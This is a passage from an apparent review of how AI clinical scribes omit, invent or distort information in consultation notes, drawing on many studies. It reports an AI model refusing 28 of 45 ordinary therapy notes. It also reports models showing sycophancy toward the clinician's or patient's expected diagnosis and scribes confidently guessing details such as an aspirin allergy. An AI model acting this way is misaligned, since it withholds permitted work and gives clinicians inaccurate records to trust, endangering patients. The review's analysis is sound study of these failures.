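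Nearly two-thirds of the errors in the audio version concerned the strength and form of a medicine, such as a 5 mg tablet. The model got these right 28% of the time from audio and 97% from video, presumably because people rarely read out a label they can both see. People do say aloud why the patient took each medicine, and both versions got that right 99% of the time.

The conditions suited a camera, because the packages were always present, the labels were newly printed and the lighting was mostly good. Menz and colleagues also refined the model's instructions using video recordings but not audio, so a scribe designed for sound might do better than 81%. A camera would still miss tablets the patient had left at home. Clinicians could get some of the same benefit without video by reading labels aloud.

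Other unspoken information is harder to put into words. The University of Edinburgh review found that AI scribes can miss facial expressions, gestures and emotional states. Menz and colleagues tested only for details of the patient and their medicines, so their results don't show whether video would help scribes capture expressions, gestures or emotions.

### Words that never reach the transcript

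Speech recognition may lose more of what patients say than of what clinicians say. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) used Google's NotebookLM, a general-purpose tool, to transcribe 12 consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. Its transcripts omitted 5.5% of the patients' words and 1.2% of the students', judged against a physician's careful transcript. The software made about as many meaning-changing errors in the patients' speech as in the students', although the patients spoke only a third as many words.

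People talking over each other accounted for 19% of the word errors. The actor who overlapped least with the students also had the smallest share of words lost, 2.0% compared with 6.4% and 7.1% for the other two. Because there were only three actors, the difference between patients and students could partly reflect the actors' voices or where they sat relative to the ceiling microphone.

AI scribes can also miss short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, reports that software failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. This figure presumably refers to sounds such as "mm-hm", since the products would be unusable if they missed a clear "yes" that often. But a patient may well answer a question about allergies with such a sound, and the answer is lost if the software misses it.

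### What the model drops

Some visits are harder to condense than others, even with a perfect transcript. The therapists whom Hossain and colleagues studied wrote about one word for every 13 spoken, while the reference notes for a set of simulated outpatient visits contained one for every 2.5. The models' drafts included 25% to 43% of the claims in the therapists' notes, but 77% to 83% of those in the outpatient notes. Some of that gap exists because the therapists' notes included things they never said aloud.

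Length limits do not seem to be the main cause of omissions. The AI notes in the rehabilitation study averaged about 37 claims, compared with 19 in the therapists' notes, so they had room for the missing facts but included other material instead. Fox and colleagues likewise found almost the same number of errors per note in one product's short and detailed templates, though that count includes all errors, not just omissions.

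The prompt makes more difference. Hossain and colleagues also tried one written for primary care, with example notes under headings such as "chief complaint" and "physical exam". With this prompt, the share of the therapists' claims captured in the drafts fell by 7 to 12 percentage points. One model at first refused to write 28 of the 45 notes because it did not treat the transcripts as valid clinical encounters. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the headings may not explain the whole drop.

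In the study by Fox and colleagues, one product repeatedly left out the working diagnosis. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note recorded the advice that followed but no diagnosis, so the next reader would see a plan without the reason for it. Reviewers upheld 53 findings of this kind, which represented about 32 distinct errors. The errors occurred in both of the product's templates, which suggests that they were caused by its note format rather than by chance. If so, the supplier could fix the problem for every customer at once.

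### Which facts go missing

Fox and colleagues grouped similar findings together, and three of the groups consist wholly or mainly of omissions.

| Missing information | Findings | Consultations | Products affected | Findings rated highly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | 3 | 71 |
| Working diagnosis | 53 | 22 | 1 | 52 |
| Advice about staying off work | 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

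Errors about allergies and medicines formed the largest group in the study, with 111 findings that came from about 47 distinct errors. In a typical omission, the patient answered a question about allergies, and the note recorded a new prescription but nothing about allergies. Twenty of the findings came from the search for invented content, so the group is not all omissions. The product that dropped diagnoses wrote two notes for each consultation, so it had two chances to make each error.

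The AI reviewers rated few of the missing work instructions as highly important. In one case, the clinician told the patient not to go to work until the problem was resolved, but the plan left this out. The omission may not affect the next doctor's treatment, but it could matter a great deal to a patient who has to justify the absence to an employer.

The omissions in the Ontario test were different. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 17 of the 20 products missed mental-health details at least once. Fox and colleagues did not find a separate group of mental-health omissions, perhaps because of the consultations they used or because their reviewers had to reject any arguable omission. It is easier to argue that a note can leave out a patient's worries than an allergy. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), which summarises another comparison of products, advises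 clinicians to check for missing psychosocial details and missing medicines.

The older research predicted that psychosocial information would be omitted most. These results are consistent with that prediction but don't confirm it, because none of the three evaluations compares psychosocial facts with equally important biomedical ones.

### When is a missing fact an error?

Writing a good note means deliberately leaving some things out. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which AI notes were shorter, and says this could mean either greater efficiency or lost information. Rating scales can hide the difference. The scale Ha and colleagues used averages the scores for comprehensiveness and conciseness with those for its other items.

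The two products that Biro and colleagues tested suggest a trade-off between omissions and irrelevant or misplaced text. One product made 55 omissions and included 4 pieces of such text, while the other made 33 omissions and included 15. They made nearly the same total number of errors, so a buyer would have to decide which kind is worse. Irrelevant text takes time to read, but the clinician can see it and delete it.

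Most omissions may be minor. Asgari and colleagues rated 17% of omissions as clinically significant, compared with 44% of insertions. But there were about nine times as many omissions, so these percentages work out to roughly 290 significant omissions and about 84 significant insertions.

Reviewers also disagree about how to count facts that appear in the wrong place. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the history but not in the allergy section. Fox and colleagues' reviewers would count the allergy as present because it appears somewhere in the note. A widely used scheme that Fox and colleagues cite would count it as missing because it is not in the required section. Biro and colleagues' classification has a separate class for misplaced text.

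Fox and colleagues had an AI model re-examine 40 suspected omissions that their reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had rejected 10 (25%) because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and another 26 because they judged the fact unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note. The sample is small, and an earlier check of 15 cases found no rejections for the first reason. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that repeated information also makes automated checks for omissions fail.

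The stricter rule makes more sense for facts that people look up quickly. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic will look at the allergy section and may not read the history. Which paragraph contains a detail matters much less for the story of an illness.

### Whose information gets lost

Poor sound seems to increase omissions. In the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits. The widest gap in scores was in a back-pain visit with background noise, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The AI scribes also performed poorly when clinicians wore masks, according to The Hospitalist.

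HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) reports that the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, though this is a quality score and not a count of missing facts. The back-pain recording was noisy, but noise may not explain the whole gap on that visit, because each visit was a different case. Still, clinicians wrote good notes from the same recording. BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025) gives more direct evidence, reporting that errors, especially omissions, rose notably when researchers added noise, and that irrelevant talk affected the scribe less.

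The evidence on accents is mixed. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe with seven English voices, including Indian, Chinese and Scottish accents, and found no significant difference in errors. According to a summary of the study, *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, most of the voices were synthetic and the 70 consultations were based on five scenarios. With so few scenarios, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and clear synthetic speech is easier to transcribe than the speech of a worried patient in a busy clinic. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) reports that speech recognition problems affected medical summaries of simulated conversations between people with African accents.

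Speech impairments have a clearer effect, though it varies by type. Draper and colleagues' scribe transcribed people with a cleft palate almost perfectly, but did much worse with phonological impairment, a disorder affecting the sound patterns of speech. The test measured lost words rather than gaps in notes, because the recordings were not of consultations. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) lists stuttering, slurred speech and speech affected by neurodegenerative disease as also substantially reducing accuracy. Some of these patients see doctors often and have complicated histories, so a gap in the record could do them more harm.

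Patients who need an interpreter face a further risk, because the scribe can repeat the interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two scribes on recordings of five scripted scenes in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. In one scene, a parent says in Spanish that a child coughs at night and wheezes, and the interpreter leaves out the wheezing. One scribe recovered the wheezing from the Spanish, but the other noted only the cough.

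Of the nine facts that the interpreter omitted, six led to an error in one scribe's note and seven in the other's. Excluding notes that denied a symptom the patient had never denied, the counts are four and six. Errors in interpreting the patient's words affected the notes far more often (8 and 10 times out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). One possible reason is that the scribes relied mainly on the English, which came from the clinician directly but from the patient only through the interpreter. Rabotin and colleagues point out that this does not explain every case. Their test was small and used the August 2025 versions of the products.

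GPs who use scribes have noticed similar patterns. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the 141 users associated more errors with consultations where several patients or carers were present, 35% with complex medical histories, and 31% with patients whose main language was not English. Fewer named speech impairment (21%), noise (20%) or cognitive impairment (13%). These are shares of GPs, not error rates, and they cover all errors, not only omissions. A GP who rarely sees patients with a speech impairment has had little chance to notice a problem, so the lower figures do not mean those patients are at less risk.

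## What do AI scribes add or get wrong?

Insertions and wrong outputs can give the next reader false information to act on, whereas omissions leave out a fact. Of the 618 findings in the study by Fox and colleagues, 207 were wrong outputs and 181 were insertions, together 63% of the total. That share would probably be lower under a more lenient review standard, which would let more omissions through. The table shows the groups of similar errors that matter most here.

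| Error | Findings | Consultations | Products | Graded critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | 3 | 79 |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | 2 | 12 |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | 3 | 30 |
| Altered diabetes result | 21 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Swelling or redness wrongly denied | 16 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
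| Alternatives recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

"Critical" means the error would plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The findings include duplicates, so the 42 invented examinations come from about 13 distinct errors and the 11 splint findings from about two. The number of consultations is a better guide to how widespread an error was.

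Fox and colleagues played recordings to two of the products but gave the third, Scribe A, a written transcript. Because Scribe A did not process audio, its errors must have arisen after transcription.

### Text from silence

Some speech recognition programs write whole sentences when nobody is speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They ran 13,140 short segments through Whisper in April and May 2023, then checked by hand those where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the real speech.

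Whisper invented text in 187 segments (1.4%). One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but Whisper added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run and one about egg wash on the second. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up relative or health problem.

The rate of invented text was higher for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%). Their recordings also had much more time without speech (41% compared with 15%), and segments with invented text tended to have more time without speech than other segments. Consultations have long pauses too, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

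The method missed any invented text that Whisper repeated identically, so 1.4% is probably too low. In December 2023, Whisper still invented text in 12 of the 187 segments, an improvement that Koenecke and colleagues attribute to an update. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same segments. But the researchers had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so a service with different weaknesses would have done well on them anyway.

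Newer tests suggest that the problem persists and is not unique to Whisper. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played 42 clips of background room noise to whisper-large-v3, which people still download about 4.6 million times a month. It wrote words for 61.9% of them. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise. Results for large-v3 itself vary widely, presumably because the researchers used different clips. They range from 40.3% in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) to 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

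These figures don't measure the error rate in consultations, which are mostly speech. Some scribes also remove long silences before transcription, which should reduce these errors. But testing a recogniser only on audio trimmed to the speech can make it look safer than it is. Zolkepli found failures in 0.41% of clips from podcasts and videos already trimmed to the speech, but in 54.7% of clips from untrimmed videos.

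Training Whisper not to write words during silence can make it miss real speech. One modified version, which its developers had trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training the software on recordings of the phrases it tends to invent, so that it also learned when to write them. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of real phrases.

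*Beyond WER* (2026) compares clean and noisy recordings of the same medical conversations and illustrates how invented speech could reach a note. In one conversation, a patient described a dull ache in one ankle. The transcript of the noisy version also included a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. Because nothing in a line like that suggests it is false, a language model can add the drug to the patient's medication list.

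Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, barely changes when a transcript contains such a line. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. "I take Metformin" adds three errors to a consultation of perhaps a thousand words, the same as three misheard words of small talk.

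### Guesses in place of blanks

A human typist who cannot make out a word can leave a gap, as the professional transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' dictation study did. The AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested often filled the gap with a specific detail. One note described a patient who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products correctly left an unknown detail blank, so the rate at which they guess is unknown.

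Some invented dates are easier to excuse. When one patient said the pain "started yesterday", the note gave the date as August 9, 2026, the day before the researchers played the recording. In a real clinic, where the scribe listens during the visit, a date worked out this way would usually be right. Changing "last December" to December 2025 is harder to defend, because the patient's stated age contradicts that year.

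The most dangerous guess in the study came from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the AI scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. This could have delayed treatment if the pain had been a heart attack.

AI scribes can invent details even when there is no inaudible speech to fill in. The Auditor General of Ontario describes notes that contained orders for blood tests or reports of anxiety, although nobody in the recordings had mentioned either. The model may have added the tests because treatment plans often include them.

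### Examinations that nobody carried out

In Fox and colleagues' study, two products recorded examinations for telephone calls by rewriting the patient's account as something the clinician had observed. In a related error, a patient reported a home temperature reading of 37°C, which the note listed among the clinician's measurements as 13.7°C.

Older research on human documentation predicted that AI scribes would invent examinations, usually with normal findings. So far, two of three products have invented examinations, which is too few to call it a general rule. The findings they wrote for the telephone calls don't fit the prediction of normal findings well, because they came from the patient's complaint. The Ontario test is closer to the prediction, since "no masses found" is a normal finding.

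Berdahl and colleagues found that doctors also document examinations they have not done, but mostly of body parts that have little to do with the visit. A doctor who leaves "throat normal" in a template can know that they didn't look at the throat, whereas a scribe that works from audio has no direct evidence of who looked at what. "It's red and raised" could be a patient describing a rash over the phone or a doctor looking at one, and the software has to work out which from the rest of the conversation.

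This difference affects who can catch the error. The clinician who signs an AI draft knows whether the consultation was by telephone, so they are well placed to spot an invented examination. A doctor who routinely writes "throat normal" has little reason to correct that line in their own notes, and might leave it in an AI draft for the same reason.

The scribe's version is worse for a later reader. If a note about chest pain records a throat examination that never happened, the error is unlikely to affect treatment of the chest pain, but an invented description of a rash suggests that a colleague has seen the rash the patient is worried about. An attentive reader might notice the contradiction if the note mentions that the consultation was by telephone, but would have no such clue after a face-to-face visit.

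Fox and colleagues could not calculate how often this happens in remote consultations because their material did not reliably show which of the other consultations were remote.

### Plans, options and denials

Much of what people say in a consultation is about things that have not happened, may never happen or are not true. A note has to preserve these distinctions, which often depend on a single word.

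In one consultation, the clinician planned to book an ECG (a heart tracing) through reception. The note recorded it as already done in clinic that day, so the next doctor might look for a result instead of making sure the test took place. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. In a third, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given in the current consultation.

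AI scribes can also record general advice as something observed in the patient. One clinician explained that a rash that does not fade under pressure can be a sign of meningitis. The note recorded that the patient had such a rash, even though the patient's rash did fade. The AI reviewers did not accept this as an error under their strict standard, so it is not among the 618 findings, but an independent clinician who checked it judged it a genuine and critical error.

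Negation errors reverse the meaning of a statement. One patient reported inflamed knees, and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note said the patient denied both. Speech recognition can cause such an error by dropping one word. In *Beyond WER*, the "don't" in "I don't see that larger circular rash" was lost from a noisy recording, and the note recorded the rash. Dictation software made similar mistakes. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes a case in which it wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. The false diagnosis of demyelination that a patient reported to Healthwatch England also came from a lost negative.

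The case that fitted no published classification involved a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The clinician suggested one, immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica", and chose a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded the spica as applied. Both apparently kept the first suggestion and missed the correction, though people often correct themselves when they talk.

Scribe A wrongly recorded the spica as applied, listed alternatives as prescriptions and recorded planned tests as done. Because it worked from a written transcript, better microphones would not have prevented these errors. Scribe A made none of the false denials about swelling or redness and invented no remote examinations. This may be because its transcript was clean or because it was a better product in those respects, but we can't tell which from this study.

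A note can also attribute a true detail to the wrong person. One product recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's, which could change a doctor's estimate of the patient's risk. In Taylor's pilot, a physician found a spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's.

### Drugs and doses

In Fox and colleagues' study, a clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The AI-written note gave the dose as "500mg up to four times daily", which is half as much. Another note replaced Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. A third listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, for a patient who took ibuprofen for period pain. When a patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.7%, the note recorded 7.0%, which would make the diabetes look better controlled than it was.

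The mix-up between Cetraben and cetirizine fits the prediction that AI scribes would confuse drugs that sound alike. The paracetamol error does not, because the note kept the strength of the tablet but left out the number of tablets. The Ontario audit does not name the drugs that the products it tested got wrong. Sound-alike errors evidently still happen, but nobody has measured what share of drug errors they make up.

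### What a patient record would prevent

A scribe with access to the patient's record would have little need to guess a name or sex, and one given the date of the visit could work out which day "yesterday" was. Invented identities and date errors account for 137 of the 618 findings. Removing the invented identities alone would lower the share of notes with an error to 27.3%. If the date errors were removed too, 140 of the 177 notes with an error would still need correcting.

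Excluding these errors also changed which product looked worst. With all errors counted, Scribe C had errors in 42.3% of its notes and Scribe B in 40.4%. Without the invented identities and dates, the figures were 30.3% and 31.9%. Both gaps are too small to rank the products, but the change in order shows why a hospital should test scribes with the same access to records they will have in practice.

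A medication list might also correct some wrong drug names. It would help less with a drug the doctor has just prescribed, or with ibuprofen, which people often buy without a prescription. The family history in the record, if correct, could expose the confusion between mother and grandmother.

Most of the other errors concern what happened in the consultation. An old record cannot show whether today's patient denied swelling, which antibiotic the doctor chose or whether the splint was applied. Appointment data could show that a consultation was by telephone, but the software might still invent an examination. One product did so even though the clinician had just said that an examination was impossible.

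### How serious are the errors?

Fox and colleagues used an AI model to grade the severity of each finding on a three-level scale. It graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, 140 as "supporting" (the error makes the record worse but would not change what happens next) and one as peripheral. Errors overall are probably less serious than these grades suggest, because earlier stages of the study had already filtered out many that the models rated unimportant. The grades also depend on the question asked. AI reviewers rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important when asked about importance, but 12 of the 44 were graded critical on the severity scale.

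Two clinicians regraded small samples without seeing the AI's grades. A physician on the research team agreed with 16 of 20 grades and thought the other four should be more serious. An independent clinician agreed with 9 of 12 and thought the other three should be less serious. Neither clinician's grades differed from the AI's by more than one level, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the scale has only three levels and nearly all grades fall in the top two.

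The two clinicians graded different findings, so their results do not show how often clinicians agree. Fox and colleagues cite other research in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were genuine. Agreement among the ten scored 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If clinicians disagree that much about whether something is an error, one clinician's severity grade is only a rough guide.

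Physicians in Taylor's pilot rated the errors in their own drafts from 0 to 5, based on the harm the errors could do if left uncorrected. Nine of the 41 drafts with invented information (22%) got a 4 or 5 for it, compared with 7 of the 64 drafts with an omission (11%). These numbers are small, but Asgari and colleagues also found that a typical insertion was more serious than a typical omission.

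Individual ratings are debatable. A false statement that a patient had diabetes got a 4, and one that a patient was on methadone, a drug used to treat opioid addiction, got a 3. Invented advice about substance abuse got a 0. The physicians rated risk in the context of a particular visit, and may have known things about the patient that made an error harmless. Taylor's summary table labels a score of 0 as "no concerns", so the 11.5% of drafts with invented information may leave out inventions that the physicians thought did not matter.

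## Do AI notes lean towards what the clinician expects?

A clinical note can favour one diagnosis without containing a false statement. Suppose a man describes two kinds of chest discomfort, a tightness when he climbs stairs and a burning after meals. If the note describes the burning in three lines and leaves out the tightness on the stairs, the next doctor will probably consider acid reflux before a heart problem.

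In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal JAMA that a language model can summarise the same records accurately in many ways, and that differences in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions", as Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes their demonstrations with ChatGPT-4. Its summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the concern was a heart attack or pneumonia. They called this sycophancy, the tendency of language models to fit their answers to what the user seems to expect. In another case, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", which makes pneumonia look more likely.

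A reviewer could catch the invented fever by comparing the summary with the report. A change of emphasis is harder to catch because each sentence is accurate. But these were illustrations from a small sample, and the software was summarising old records for a task that included the suspected diagnosis. An AI scribe normally gets no such instruction, but it does process what the clinician says aloud and may also have a list of the patient's existing diagnoses.

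### When the clinician names a suspicion

Clinicians often say what they suspect partway through a visit, such as "This sounds like reflux." The language model drafts the note from a transcript that includes that remark, so it might keep the symptoms that fit the suspected diagnosis and drop the others. Nobody seems to have measured this in AI scribes, and the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

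In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), language models played the clinician in conversations with patients who held a mistaken belief about their diagnosis. Every model shifted towards the patient's belief to some degree. But after three rounds of pressure over one type of belief, GPT-5.6 Luna had changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%. When the patient insisted on a made-up disease, the model changed its diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations and adopted the made-up disease in 2.8%. So the pressure often changed the model's diagnosis without making it agree with the patient.

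That experiment differs from an AI scribe's work because the pressure came from the patient and the model was choosing a diagnosis instead of recording a conversation. *FramingQA* (2026), which tests something closer to a clinician's passing remark, found that models answer inconsistently about the same facts when the assumption in the question changes, in medicine as well as in law, finance and robotics. It attributes this to models reasoning from the assumption, not to social pressure. A clinician's remark such as "This sounds like reflux" could affect a note in the same way, even if nobody asks the software to agree.

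Models also change the emphasis of texts they summarise. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most models altered the framing of interviews and product reviews in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that news summaries by 27 models often had higher rates of framing than summaries written by people, including on public health. Neither study tested whether the emphasis moved towards what a particular reader expected.

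### When "possibly" disappears

A tentative remark can become a firm diagnosis if the note drops one word. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for signs of this in 62,811 pairs of note sections from University of California clinics. Each pair contained the AI draft and the version the clinician signed. They searched the passages clinicians had reworded for 536 terms that can affect how certain a statement sounds, such as "likely" and "definitely".

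About 90% of the sections had no relevant edits. Among the rest, clinicians made 3,440 less certain and 2,516 more certain, and in 612 the changes balanced out. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly", which clinicians did 71 times.

HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), an article on a medical coding site, concludes that drafts tend to sound surer than the clinician was. The study can't establish this, because the researchers compared drafts with signed notes, not with what anyone said during the visit. A clinician might have sounded confident then and added caution to the note later.

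The apparent shift towards uncertainty may also come largely from clinicians writing more. Reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, and the number of search terms in them rose from 6,990 to 10,381, so the rate barely changed, from about 2.9 terms per 100 words to 3.0. Because the search list has 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, longer passages will tend to look less certain. The main comparison also left out sentences that clinicians added or deleted whole, which outnumbered the reworded ones by about seven to one.

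Clinicians' explanations for their edits are better evidence that some drafts are too confident. In the interview study *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, their reasons included overconfident statements without evidence. But hedging can also serve as legal protection, which is how clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" in interviews cited by Zhou and colleagues.

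Audits with a strict review standard will undercount errors where the note drops uncertainty. Fox and colleagues searched for plans and possibilities that the note recorded as done or definite. Their reviewers upheld 25 of 552 suspected errors of this kind (4.5%), the lowest share for any type of error, probably because people can nearly always argue about how firm a statement should be.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes clinician-written notes that also turned tentative remarks into firm ones. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. Language models trained on notes like these may learn to leave out expressions of doubt such as "I think".

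Severity can change in a similar way. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that a physician who tried a tool for summarising patients' records found it had described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate". This is one example from a different task, but a reader who already suspected serious valve disease would have little reason to question the word "severe".

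### Whose words the note uses

A patient's "my heart goes funny" might become "palpitations" in the note. This translation helps the next doctor but can lose part of what the patient meant. AI scribes may do less of it than one would expect. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that AI drafts often use lay phrasing, which clinicians then revise to fit professional conventions, so some of the translation in a signed note is the clinician's.

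Some wording also affects how the next reader sees the patient. *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about documentation, compares a patient who comes in "with 10/10 pain" and one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The second wording casts doubt on pain that the first presents as fact. According to *Words Matter*, clinicians who read case descriptions with stigmatising language were more likely to have negative attitudes towards the patient.

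*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched 66,297 pairs of AI drafts and signed sections for 251 terms from earlier research on stigma. It found at least one term in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions.

Neither figure shows how often notes are stigmatising, because many of the terms are usually harmless. "Control", as in "blood pressure under good control", made up 35% of the matches in the drafts. The list also includes "failure", as in "heart failure". The terms clinicians added and removed are more informative.

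| Term | Times clinicians removed it | Times clinicians added it |
|---|---|---|
| control | 1,101 | 831 |
| believes | 619 | 481 |
| unsure | 474 | 252 |
| states | 67 | 1,176 |
| apparently | 8 or fewer | 853 |
| refused | 12 | 109 |

Clinicians added "apparently" and "refused" far more often than they removed them, and both can suggest that the patient is unreliable or difficult. They also added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian", meaning someone who gives a confused account of their illness, 11 times. The word "states" is harder to judge because a word search cannot separate uses that imply doubt from those that only show the information came from the patient, which a faithful note should make clear.

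On this evidence, clinicians' edits add more potentially stigmatising words than they remove. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether a word in a draft came from the patient, the clinician or the software; a patient may have described himself as drunk, for example. Fox and colleagues did not look for biased language, so their results neither support nor contradict this finding.

A note can also lose the patient's perspective without using a loaded word. The University of Edinburgh review found that AI summaries tend to prioritise clinical information, and concludes that designers must preserve the patient's voice. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that AI summaries of consultations were less patient-centred than reference summaries, and concluded that current models are poorly equipped to capture personal, emotional and value-based information.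 These summaries were meant specifically to capture what mattered to the patient, so the results may not apply to ordinary notes. Clinicians' own notes have a similar weakness. Michael Weiner and colleagues found them less thorough about issues that the patient had raised.

### Content that supports a billing code

In the United States, the certainty of a diagnosis can affect the bill. HCC Buddy explains that coders in outpatient clinics must code the symptom rather than the diagnosis when the note calls the diagnosis "probable" or "suspected". If a draft changes "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a claim for a cough can become a claim for pneumonia. For hospital inpatients, however, coders treat an uncertain diagnosis as if it were established.

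Suppliers have a commercial reason to produce notes that support billing. ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, reports that recent AI scribes produce "billable clinical documentation" and suggest codes, and that some search a patient's history for possible diagnoses. HIT Consultant reports that one supplier, Ambience, advertises more than $13,000 in extra annual revenue per clinician. Togunwa and Platt argue that AI scribes inherit the billing logic of the record systems they feed into, even if nobody intends to inflate a claim.

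Billing has changed at organisations that use AI scribes, but the cause is unclear. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards higher-paying visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. Medicare changed its rules for office visits in the middle of that period, and scribes based on large language models became common only near its end. Trilliant thinks the likely explanation is that documentation now follows the billing rules more closely. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher suggests that doctors had previously billed for less work than they did.

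A study led by A Jay Holmgren compared physicians who adopted scribes with those who did not. According to UCSF, adopters produced 1.81 more relative value units (the points that determine payment for US medical services) a week. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, which would account for part of the increase. Insurers denied the same proportion of claims in both groups. That is limited reassurance, because an insurer who checks a claim against the note would approve the claim if both contained the same exaggeration.

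These studies show what clinicians billed, but not whether the conversation supported it. Saul Weiner and colleagues checked this for human-written notes by comparing the billing level each note supported with a secret recording of the visit. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI scribes.

Clinicians may add some of the extra billing content themselves. Those interviewed in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they had to add details of severity and decision-making to drafts. Several said the software could propose a diagnosis but left them to complete the billing form. A comparison should therefore include the draft as well as the signed note, so that content the clinician added isn't attributed to the software.

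### Why a bias rate of 1.1% is weak evidence

The physicians in Taylor's pilot evaluation reported bias in 4 of 356 AI drafts (1.1%), where bias meant including or omitting information in a way that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or protected groups. That definition would not normally cover a history that favoured reflux over heart disease, so the low rate is little evidence about whether AI notes lean towards what the clinician expects.

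Even with a better question, the physicians would have been the wrong people to ask, because each rated drafts of their own visits. A draft that leaned towards the diagnosis they suspected would confirm what they already thought. A physician who had said "this sounds like reflux" would probably find a note full of reflux symptoms accurate and well focused. Someone who had read only the patient's side of the conversation would be better placed to notice that the note left out what the patient said about the stairs.

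### How to test for it directly

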